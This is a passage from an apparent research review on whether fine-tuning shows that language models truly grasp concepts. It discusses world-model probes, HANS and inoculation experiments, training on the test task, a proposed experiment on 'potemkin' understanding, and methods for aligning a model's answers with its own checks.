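| Linear readout from the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear readout from the unchanged model | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

Their explanation is that every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the model could fit these examples without tracking speed and distance. In the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with speed or distance fell by about 0.15, which is a real loss but well short of the erasure that Internò and colleagues describe.

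The comparison may also have been uneven, because the readout seems to have trained on 10,000 systems with varied stars while fine-tuning used the narrower data. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, also differed from the original study. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, while Vafa and colleagues tried nothing above 0.0005 in their solar-system test and settled on 0.0002, so fine-tuning may have damaged the model more in the repeat than in the original. The complaint about identical stars doesn't apply to the larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues, where the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten.

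Even a good readout doesn't show that the model contains Newton's law. Force is a smooth function of position, so a linear formula may be able to approximate it from the values of any model that tracks position and orbit well, including one that only continues ellipses. Internò and colleagues recovered a formula of 1/r² plus a leftover term, and for Venus the correlation was only about 0.4. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show how readouts can mislead. They added noise to the next-state predictions of an exact simulator of a pole balanced on a cart. The current state remained perfectly readable, but the predictions and the control that relied on them got worse.

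Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had learned to predict a simulated supernova only poorly. The readout of the supernova's energy was off by 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the energy during the test.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows that a small transformer can contain a structure, use it, and still not extend it after a small fine-tune. Park trained the model on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle that three of them form. The model never saw coordinates, but a map of the world was readable from its internal values. Park then added 100 fictional cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning on one kind of question at a time. The model could also answer other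 kinds of question about the new cities after training on angles, but it could answer only distance questions after training on distances.

The model had a map, and the new cities weren't too hard to place on it. When Park included them from the start, the model located them as well as any others. Fine-tuning on distances seems to have stored the new cities somewhere the other tasks didn't use. So although a failed fine-tune can't prove that a model lacks a law, it does show that this training didn't lead the model to apply one. Vafa and colleagues set out to measure something close to that, since their probe concerns how a model learns, not what its internal values encode. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says they were asking whether AI has made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether it can.

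### Othello and a missing minus sign

If the probe measures how useful a model's learning is, models with better scores should learn related tasks more easily. Vafa and colleagues tested this with Othello, a game where two players place black and white tiles on an 8 × 8 board. They trained five types of network on lists of moves, and all five predicted a legal move more than 99% of the time. The state is the full board. The table compares networks that started from random values with networks that had first learned to predict moves. The last column gives results for a new task, predicting which colour has more tiles.

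| Network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

The trained networks were worst at distinguishing boards that allow the same legal moves. For these pairs, the transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for other pairs. This resembles the case of the ellipses, because training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish these boards.

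In the tables published by Vafa and colleagues, networks with higher combined probe scores did worse on three new tasks. Vafa and colleagues report the opposite, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for accuracy, but they print these without their signs. Recalculating them from the tables, using the combined score the paper describes, gives almost exactly the same numbers with a minus sign. One extreme case, the RNN that started from random values, accounts for much of this, but the correlations stay negative without it. Respecting state, taken alone, does correlate with better accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8.

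The transformer's results show the problem most clearly. Learning to predict moves didn't improve either of its probe scores, yet it raised accuracy on the new task by 20 percentage points. The new tasks probably had far more training data than the probe's 100 examples. A poor probe score may therefore mean only that the model needs more examples before it can use what it has learned.

### Language models and the same orbits

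Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but called the forces "outcomes" without explaining what they were.

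The models mostly did badly across five solar systems. The best-fitting formula was F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. With only five systems, these formulas may largely reflect differences between systems, which the models could have copied from the ten known values.

This test probably doesn't measure knowledge of gravity at all. In the paper's printed example, the force rises by only about 11% over the whole sequence, so a smooth curve through the known points would give good answers without any physics. A model that fails may simply have trouble writing out 450 numbers accurately. The researchers also didn't ask the models to state Newton's law, which all three could almost certainly have done, so the test doesn't measure a gap between stating the law and applying it. It would be better to ask for the law first, then tell the models that the outcomes are forces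 and ask for only a few of them.

The orbit experiment is useful for interpreting other tests of language models. A model can predict an orbit correctly by continuing an ellipse, without using the law of gravity, much as a language model can answer a question correctly from a surface cue. When a small fine-tune fails to improve how a model applies a concept, as with Llama 3 on the PhysiCo questions, the model may still have learned something relevant that the fine-tuning didn't draw on.

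## Fine-tuning on the test itself

A model that fails a set of questions will usually do better after fine-tuning on similar ones. It may have learned to apply the concept, or it may only have found a surface cue in the new training data. Researchers encountered this problem years before ChatGPT, in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Word overlap as a surface cue

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". Many of these models train on MNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were getting many pairs right simply by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second.

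The cue works well on MNLI. Among the training pairs where it applies, "yes" is the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261. But it fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail "The actor paid the judge".

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to detect models that rely on the cue. It uses 30 sentence patterns, with 1,000 pairs for each. A model that relies only on the cue would always answer "yes", but "yes" is right for only half of the patterns. Some patterns test for narrower versions of the cue, such as treating any complete clause in the first sentence as true. A model that does this would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

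BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84% on MNLI's own test after training on MNLI. On HANS it got 97% of the "yes" pairs right but only 12% of the "no" pairs (16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions of the cue).

HANS also includes a human comparison, which the potemkin benchmark lacks. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on "yes" and "no" pairs, so the same cue doesn't seem to have caused their mistakes.

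### How far BERT's gain reached

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs that followed the same 30 patterns as HANS but did not appear in it. BERT's accuracy on every type of HANS question now rounded to 100%, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT could have got a perfect score by memorising the 30 patterns, without learning what entailment is, because the test pairs differed from the new training pairs only in details such as their nouns and verbs. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran the training five more times, each time leaving out six patterns and testing BERT on those six. The last row of the table averages the results over all 30 patterns.

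| BERT's training data | "Yes" pairs right | "No" pairs right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 97% | 12% | 55% |
| MNLI and all 30 patterns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNLI and 24 patterns, tested on the other six | 73% | 56% | 64% |

BERT improved by 45 points on patterns it had trained on and by about 9 points on patterns it hadn't, so about a fifth of the gain carried over. It got many more "no" pairs right but also started to reject "yes" pairs that it had previously accepted.

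Some of the failures came from new surface cues. BERT got 0% of the passive "yes" pairs right when its training data included passive sentences only with the answer "no", and 0% of the passive "no" pairs right when the data included them only with the answer "yes". It had apparently learned to answer by whether the sentence was passive. Something similar happened with sentences that open with a word like "unless" or "because". BERT's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", where the answer is "no", but fell from 100% to 3% on the matching pairs with "because", where the answer is "yes".

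Other results are more encouraging. When both adverb patterns were left out of training, BERT's accuracy on sentences that begin with words like "probably" still rose from 8% to 84%, and it got 96% right on sentences that begin with words like "certainly". A general shift towards "no" can't explain both results, because the correct answer depends on what the adverb means.

BERT also improved on an outside dataset of comparisons, where a typical trap reverses which of two animals is nastier. HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. Accuracy on the "no" pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the "yes" pairs stayed at 100%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose more on short sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

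BERT is tiny by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of what models can do in 2026, but they show how misleading a perfect score after fine-tuning can be. They also suggest that BERT already had some of the knowledge it needed. Before the extra training, it wrongly predicted entailment for every pair like "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", although earlier work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects. After training on other patterns, it got all of these pairs right. McCoy and colleagues argue that MNLI had too few examples showing how this knowledge bears on entailment.

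### Inoculation and its three outcomes

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, published the same year, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) used this kind of retraining to diagnose failures. They start with a model that does well on an original test and badly on a challenge set, a collection of questions designed to make models fail. They fine-tune it on a small number of challenge questions, by analogy with a vaccine, then retest it on both. They describe three outcomes.

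In the first outcome, the model catches up on the challenge set and does no worse on the original test. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original training data lacked variety and that the model could handle such questions once it had seen a few. In the second, neither score changes, which they take as a sign that the model has a fundamental weakness. In the third, the score on the original test falls, usually while the challenge score rises. This suggests that the two datasets conflict, for instance because each contains its own surface cues.

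They applied the method to six challenge sets, using small networks older than BERT. The first five sets in the table concern entailment and the last concerns reading comprehension.

| Challenge set | What makes it difficult | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the second sentence | Gap closes, no loss |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the second sentence | Gap closes, no loss |
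| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the first sentence | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | Gap closes, original score falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | About 60% of the gap closes, original score falls |

For word overlap and negation, one of the networks, ESIM, needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that these two sets exposed a hole in the training data. But ESIM may have learned to ignore the same meaningless phrase in every challenge question, rather than to judge entailment without relying on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues found that ESIM, trained on MNLI alone, got only 1% to 2% of the "no" pairs in HANS right. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether their 100 examples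 would have helped with those pairs.

The numerical set shows that a model can close the gap without learning the skill being tested. ESIM closed it completely after 100 examples, which is far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of the questions correctly. For example, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the questions, and the answer to 95% of those was "neutral". The drop on the original test was a useful warning, because rules like these don't work on ordinary questions.

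"Fundamental weakness" is too strong a label for the second outcome. Fine-tuning may fail because there was too little of it, which may be what happened when researchers trained Llama 3 and Mistral on grids. ESIM's length-mismatch gap was only 2.5 points before fine-tuning, so there was little to fix. Liu and colleagues also warn that a challenge set where most questions have the same answer will automatically produce the third outcome, because the model only has to learn that answer.

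Later work found the third outcome again. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), RoBERTa models judged whether a statement follows from a table. Fine-tuning them on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on altered questions but reduced it on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses the concern that inoculated question-answering models overfit to quirks of the challenge set.

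Identifying any of the three outcomes requires testing the model on both the original test and the challenge set, but not on a different challenge set for the same weakness. That additional test would show whether the model had learned anything beyond cues specific to the first set.

### Giving every model the same practice

Larger fine-tuning datasets raise a related problem, because they can teach a model how to answer a type of question as well as the answers themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The training data need not include any test questions, so this isn't cheating. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions from other sources.

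They compared 56 base models (models without later training as chatbots) on two benchmarks, MMLU for exam knowledge and GSM8K for grade-school mathematics. They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because developers had begun around then to report practices of this kind. To compare the two groups fairly, they fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

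where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pre-training, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score for guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones that used equally large amounts of computation.

Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. As a control, they fine-tuned only some of the older models, then tried to cancel the resulting advantage by fine-tuning all the models.

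| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models' lead over untouched copies, after fine-tuning | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same, after equal further fine-tuning | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Giving the models equal practice removed almost all of the newer models' lead. In the control experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created a similar lead and removed it the same way, which supports the explanation that the newer models had simply practiced more. They found much the same in a further check on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

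Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the standard procedure doesn't list the options and selects the complete answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead under this procedure. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. The older models could identify the right answers about as well as the newer ones but were worse at choosing a letter.

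That explanation fits the mathematics results less well. Training on 600,000 problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as the format of GSM8K, so the newer models' lead could have been a real difference in ability. Other models can reach the same score after equal fine-tuning, but this doesn't show which part of the training helped.

The main lesson for a study of potemkins is to separate practice with the format from practice with the concept. The seven models in the potemkin benchmark had probably answered many yes-or-no questions in training, so format practice might help them less than it helped the older base models. It could still help with unusual tasks, such as writing a payoff matrix that a program can read.

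### Trained questions that models still get wrong

Fine-tuned models can fail even on the questions they were trained on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models on their own training examples. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of these examples.

To measure this, Xue and colleagues turned each training example into a multiple-choice question. For example, if the target answer defined deep learning as a method based on neural networks, the wrong options might call it a rule-based system or a traditional statistical method. The model answered each question five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model was right in fewer than 20% of the attempts, meaning it got all five wrong.

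The result is ambiguous because the models were trained on written answers but tested on multiple-choice questions. A model might reproduce the definition of deep learning word for word and still choose the wrong option. It would have learned the text without being able to use it for a different task, which is close to a potemkin. Guessing could also explain some of the errors. On a question with four options, a model that guesses independently each time will be wrong five times in a row about 24% of the time. But Xue and colleagues report that the same examples failed in repeated tests, so guessing probably doesn't explain most of the 15.3%.

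They identify five causes and try a remedy for each.

| Suspected cause | Remedy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks background knowledge | More pre-training on relevant documents | 9.4 to 14.1 points |
| The model is confident of a different answer | More pre-training on relevant documents | 1.6 to 2.8 points |
| Training examples contradict each other | Remove wrong examples and keep conflicting ones in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 points |
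| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | Shuffle the data and repeat forgotten examples | 1.2 to 1.5 points |
| Training stops too early for difficult examples | Train for longer where it helps | 1.8 to 1.9 points |

These gains are in overall accuracy on various benchmarks, so they don't show how many of the unlearned examples each remedy fixed, and they are only indirect evidence for the causes. For instance, more pre-training on medical documents would probably improve a medical score even if the unlearned examples had failed for some reason other than missing knowledge. But Xue and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning alone hardly helped with missing knowledge, so that cause at least seems distinct from too little practice.

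Contradictory examples are probably a problem in the potemkin data. Similar Reddit posts, for instance, may well have different labels, and a model that still fails on them after training may be failing because the labels conflict. Any fine-tuning study should therefore also report accuracy on the training questions. If a model hasn't learned those, its failure on new concepts is not evidence about transfer.

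### Nobody has fine-tuned on the potemkin benchmark

No published study appears to fine-tune a model on the potemkin benchmark or on a direct copy of it. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't try it. In their conclusion, they say a promising direction is to build the detection and reduction of potemkins into how developers train and test models.

The closest training study is *CORE*, which uses reinforcement learning on quizzes about mathematical concepts. *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning* (2025) is also close. It compares several ways of fine-tuning four code models on data organised around programming concepts. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning noticeably increased how often the models' programs worked, but barely improved their score for handling the concepts consistently. A method that gave extra weight to the parts of a program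 that change when the concept changes did better on both measures.

That result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on potemkin questions could raise accuracy without much improving the model's understanding of the concepts. But the researchers split their dataset randomly into equal halves for training and testing. Unless they also kept some concepts out of training, both halves probably cover the same ones, so even the better method may have improved only answers to new questions about familiar concepts.

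### An experiment that could settle the question

In a better experiment, researchers would choose which concepts to hold out before training starts. For example, they could fine-tune a model on yes-or-no questions about eight of the benchmark's twelve literary techniques and six of its nine game theory concepts, then test it at every level of transfer.

| Level of transfer | Test questions |
|---|---|
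| Reworded items | The training cases in different words |
| New items | New cases of the 14 trained concepts |
| New task | Write or edit examples of the 14 trained concepts |
| New concepts | Yes-or-no questions about the other four literary techniques and three game theory concepts |
| New domain | Yes-or-no questions about the eleven psychological biases |

The researchers would repeat the training with different concepts left out, and with each of the three domains left out in turn. Otherwise the result might depend on whether the unseen concepts happened to be easy. Closely related concepts should also be either all included in the training or all left out. If a model trains on the Shakespearean sonnet, a question about another rhyme scheme is a fairly weak test of a new concept.

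The researchers should first find out which concepts the model can already define, preferably by having it write a definition and also pick out the right one from near misses. They should keep that list fixed. Otherwise, if fine-tuning damaged the model's definitions of difficult concepts, those concepts would drop out of the potemkin rate, which could then fall even if the model applied the remaining concepts no better than before. After training, they should test the definitions again, along with the model's other abilities, to detect the third of Liu and colleagues' outcomes.

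The experiment also needs a control for practice with the question format. A second copy of the model could train on the same number of yes-or-no questions about unrelated concepts, such as biological ones, with the same wording and length. Only improvement beyond that copy's would count as evidence of learning about the trained concepts. The comparison is harder for unseen concepts, because practice at applying biological definitions might improve how the model applies definitions in general. A third copy could therefore train on yes-or-no questions of the same form that require no concept, such as whether a passage mentions a particular word.

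The researchers also need to check separately for surface cues. Before training the language model, they could test how well a simple program predicts the answers from length, punctuation and individual words, much as three rules solved most of the numerical reasoning set. They should also report results separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". For some patterns, BERT's improvement on HANS came almost entirely from answering "no" more often, which a combined score would have hidden.

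A test should reword each question in several ways, because a single rewording could make a model look much better or worse than it is. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that even reasoning models' scores fluctuate strongly between variations of a simple problem that keep its structure and difficulty the same. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* compared models with human ratings of words and found that fine-tuning largely reshuffled which words the model matched well and which it matched badly. A study of potemkins should therefore report the result for every concept, since an average could hide losses on some concepts behind gains on others.

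The existing benchmark is too small to reliably detect a modest gain on unseen concepts. Its 2,030 classification answers come from seven models answering the same 290 questions, or about nine per concept. Even if each concept were held out of training in turn, so that all 290 questions could be used for testing, a comparison before and after training would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, assuming the answers were independent. Under the same assumption, reliably detecting a gain of five points would take about 1,200 questions. Using the same questions before and after training would reduce that number, but answers about the same concept tend to be right or wrong together, which would increase it. Adding concepts would probably help more than adding questions about the current 32.

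Literary techniques and game theory would be the easiest to expand. A program can check whether a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so researchers could generate thousands of games with reliable labels. The psychological biases would need new cases with clearer facts than the Reddit posts.

### A worked example with invented results

Suppose a model starts at 72.5% accuracy, the actual average for the seven models in the classification task. All the results after training are invented, as is the assumption that the model starts at the same accuracy on both sets of concepts.

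| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Potemkin rate before | Potemkin rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items, trained concepts | 72.5% | 95% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| New items, unseen concepts | 72.5% | 74% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| An equal mixture of both | 72.5% | 84.5% | 0.55 | 0.31 |

After the usual correction for guessing, the rate is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10 for trained concepts and 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52 for unseen ones.

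Accuracy rose by 22.5 points on trained concepts but only 1.5 points on unseen ones, so about 7% of the gain carried over, compared with about a fifth for BERT on HANS. The 1.5-point gain could easily be due to chance or practice with the format. A study that split its questions at random would measure only the first row, and could report that fine-tuning had removed more than four-fifths of the potemkins. Even a test with equal numbers of trained and unseen concepts would show the potemkin rate falling by almost half.

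If the checks found no reliance on surface cues, this model would have learned to apply the trained concepts better. That would help someone who needed only those concepts, such as a teacher who wants a program to recognise a fixed list of literary techniques. But the model would still be about as likely as before to define any other concept correctly and then misapply it. Fine-tuning would have fixed that more general problem only if accuracy on unseen concepts had risen too. If that accuracy had reached 90%, the potemkin rate on those concepts would have fallen to 0.20, and a gain that large would be hard to explain unless the model had become better at using definitions it already knew.

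## Fine-tuning a model to agree with its own judgements

Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a model on the potemkin benchmark, but since 2023 researchers have tried to train away a closely related fault, in which a model gives an answer and then rejects it when asked to check. Li and colleagues, whose opening example is ChatGPT rejecting its own answer to 7 + 8, call the model a generator when it answers and a validator when it checks. Their remedy, consistency fine-tuning, needs no answer key, which makes it inexpensive but also means the training doesn't show which of two contradictory responses is right.

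### One subtraction through the loop

Li and colleagues ask for a wrong answer half of the time, or have the model choose between two texts in random order, so that it can't score well by approving everything. Guessing then gives 50% agreement. One of their arithmetic questions is 89,541 − 9,374. The example below shows how it would go through the loop, with invented verdicts.

1. The model writes one answer that should be right, 80,167, and one that should be wrong, 98,815.
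2. In separate queries, the same model works through the subtraction and judges each answer. Suppose it says "true" both times.
3. The verdict on 80,167 matches the request for a right answer, so the trainers keep that pair. The verdict on 98,815 doesn't match, so they discard it.
4. They fine-tune the model with LoRA to make the kept answers and verdicts more probable.
5. The fine-tuned model answers and judges again. More pairs now agree, and the trainers use them to fine-tune the original model afresh.

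Suppose the model fails to borrow and writes 80,267 as the correct answer. If it makes the same mistake when checking, its answer and its check agree, and the pair goes into the training data.

The filter therefore helps less if the model tends to misjudge the same answers it gets wrong. Before training, Alpaca-30B, an open model from 2023, got 66.8% of arithmetic answers right and judged 74.3% of answers correctly. If its mistakes in checking were unrelated to its mistakes in answering, about 85% of the answers it approved would be right, but the figure would stay at 66.8% if it approved wrong answers as often as right ones.

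### How much agreement rose

Li and colleagues ran three rounds on six tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Alpaca-30B agreed with itself.

| Task | Before | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 62.9 | 82.6 | 96.5 |
| Changing one number in an equation to reach a new total | 71.2 | 82.4 | 97.0 |
| Staying in character when a task conflicts with the persona | 49.0 | 87.0 | 98.0 |
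| Trivia questions | 79.9 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Rewriting text in a given style | 75.9 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
| Answering harmful questions harmlessly | 51.6 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Average | 65.1 | 85.9 | 94.1 |

In a control run, fine-tuning the model on all its answers and verdicts, without discarding the contradictions, left average agreement at 63.4%, so the filter was responsible for the gain. Some of the gain may still have come from easier cases, because a model can agree with itself more often by making its deliberately wrong answers more obviously wrong. The agreement score doesn't distinguish this from better checking.

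Agreement also rose on three sets of questions outside the training data.

| Test | Before | After self-training | After consistency fine-tuning | Level of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia from another collection | 71.4% | 68.3% | 86.1% | New items |
| Harmful questions on new topics | 75.3% | 75.7% | 89.9% | New items |
| Twelve new writing styles | 65.9% | 70.3% | 87.1% | New concepts |

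Li and colleagues count each new style as a new task. A style such as "humorous" is better described as a new concept, since the model's tasks are still rewriting and comparing. Several of the new styles are also close to trained ones. The model was trained on "witty", "punning" and "playful" before being tested on "humorous", and on "optimistic" before "positive". "Succinct" and "experimental" are further from the trained styles, but Li and colleagues don't report results for individual styles. They also didn't test on a new domain, for example by training only on writing styles and testing on arithmetic.

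### Whether the answers got better

Accuracy rose too, but less evenly. All figures are percentages, and GPT-4 graded the answers for the persona, style and harmful-question tasks.

| Task | Answers: before | Round 1 | Round 3 | Checks: before | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.8 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 86.9 | 82.9 |
| Changing one number | 44.1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 97.0 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
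| Persona | 41.8 | 77.7 | 83.7 | 81.7 | 91.6 | 99.6 |
| Trivia | 66.3 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| Style | 89.2 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| Harmful questions | 75.4 | 86.6 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

After three rounds, answers had improved by 10 points on average, but the persona task accounted for about 70% of that. Answers to arithmetic and harmful questions improved less. On the trivia and style tasks, only the model's checking clearly improved, and plain self-training produced answers at least as good. Li and colleagues suggest that when a model is much better at one role, the pairs that pass the filter mostly reflect that role, so the model improves only at the weaker one.

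Agreement kept rising after the first round, while average answer accuracy went from 76% to 77% and then down to 74%. In arithmetic, 27.3% of the answers offered as right after round 3 were wrong, but the model contradicted itself in only 3.5% of all cases. Even if every contradiction involved an answer offered as right, the contradictions would cover only 7% of those answers. So at least a fifth of the answers offered as right were wrong answers that the model also approved, assuming both figures come from comparable questions.

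The same calculation gives at least 46% for the task of changing one number, although the model still checked 96% of equations correctly. One possible explanation is that the check tests only whether the new equation is true, so a model could break the rule by changing two numbers and still pass.

### RankAlign

Li and colleagues only test answers that a model actually gives. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also covers answers a model might have given. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completes "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answers "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. It also answers "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". *RankAlign* therefore measures the correlation between an answer's probability and how strongly the model favours "yes" when asked whether that answer is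 correct, across many right and wrong answers.

RankAlign, their training method, takes two question-and-answer pairs, w and l, where the model gives the answer in w the higher probability. It then minimises

−log σ(β[log P(yes | w) − log P(yes | l)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as "yes" becomes more probable for w than for l. The validator thus learns to copy the generator's ranking, whether or not that ranking is right.

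The last column below is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank among possible continuations, times 100. It would be 100 if the right answer always ranked first.

| Task for Gemma-2-2B | Correlation before | After consistency fine-tuning | After RankAlign | Rank score, before → after RankAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a thing's category | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 19.4 → 22.1 |
| Synonyms in context | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 17.9 → nearly 0 |
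| Last word of a passage | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 79.0 → 52.9 |
| Trivia | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 52.8 → 9.6 |

The trivia row is the clearest case of agreement rising while correctness falls. RankAlign roughly tripled the correlation, but right answers dropped far down the generator's ranking. The Llama models in the study lost little accuracy on the trivia and last-word tasks, so this damage was not inevitable.

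Transfer to new concepts was strong. Even when none of the words for things or categories in the test had appeared in the training data, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.93. Transfer to new tasks was less consistent. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation for trivia by 0.20 but lowered it for last words by 0.11, and training on trivia lowered it for categories by 0.20.

### Rare answers and labelled ones

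Part of the gap that RankAlign closes isn't a contradiction at all. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good validator should accept both, but no sensible generator would name oganesson as often as helium. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by scoring an answer as

log P(answer | request for a right answer) − log P(answer | request for a wrong answer)

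A common word is probable after either request, so its frequency roughly cancels out. A simpler correction subtracts the answer's log probability when no question is given. On instructions such as "write an email with ten placeholders", this raised the correlation for a Gemma 2 model from 0.16 to 0.44 before any training.

Their training method, FLORA, trains the generator to match the validator, the reverse of RankAlign, and adds examples labelled right or wrong. The table shows results for two open models on short programming problems. "Ranking" is the percentage chance that a working program scores higher than a faulty one, where guessing gives 50.

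| Training | Gemma 4 31B: correlation | Ranking | Qwen 3.5 9B: correlation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 72.9 | 0.30 | 65.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on labels | 0.29 | 84.5 | 0.56 | 94.1 |
| Consistency fine-tuning | 0.49 | 74.9 | 0.54 | 92.6 |
| RankAlign | 0.41 | 86.9 | 0.70 | 90.2 |
| FLORA (version with the formula above) | 0.76 | 94.2 | 0.69 | 88.9 |

For Gemma, consistency fine-tuning more than doubled the correlation but hardly improved the ranking, while ordinary fine-tuning on labels improved the ranking but hardly improved the correlation. FLORA did best on both. But for Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning ranked programs best, so it is hard to say how much of FLORA's success comes from agreement and how much from labels. The researchers scored fixed sets of programs and did not show that the models' own first answers improved.

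Larger models from 2026 still have a gap between answering and checking, at least for facts. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that when GPT-5.4 was asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it got only about half right. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

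### Mistakes that are already consistent

Agreement is still useful evidence that an answer is right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several variants of financial exam questions, for example with the options reordered or the wording changed. About 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. But nearly 90% of all answers were highly consistent, so that group contained 60% of the mistakes. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The study measured agreement across variants of a question, not between a model's answers and its own checks of them, but a filter that kept only the highly consistent answers would keep most of the mistakes.

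Adding a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that training with signals from other models narrowed the gap between answering and checking. But Zhang and colleagues found that their two models shared consistent mistakes about 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

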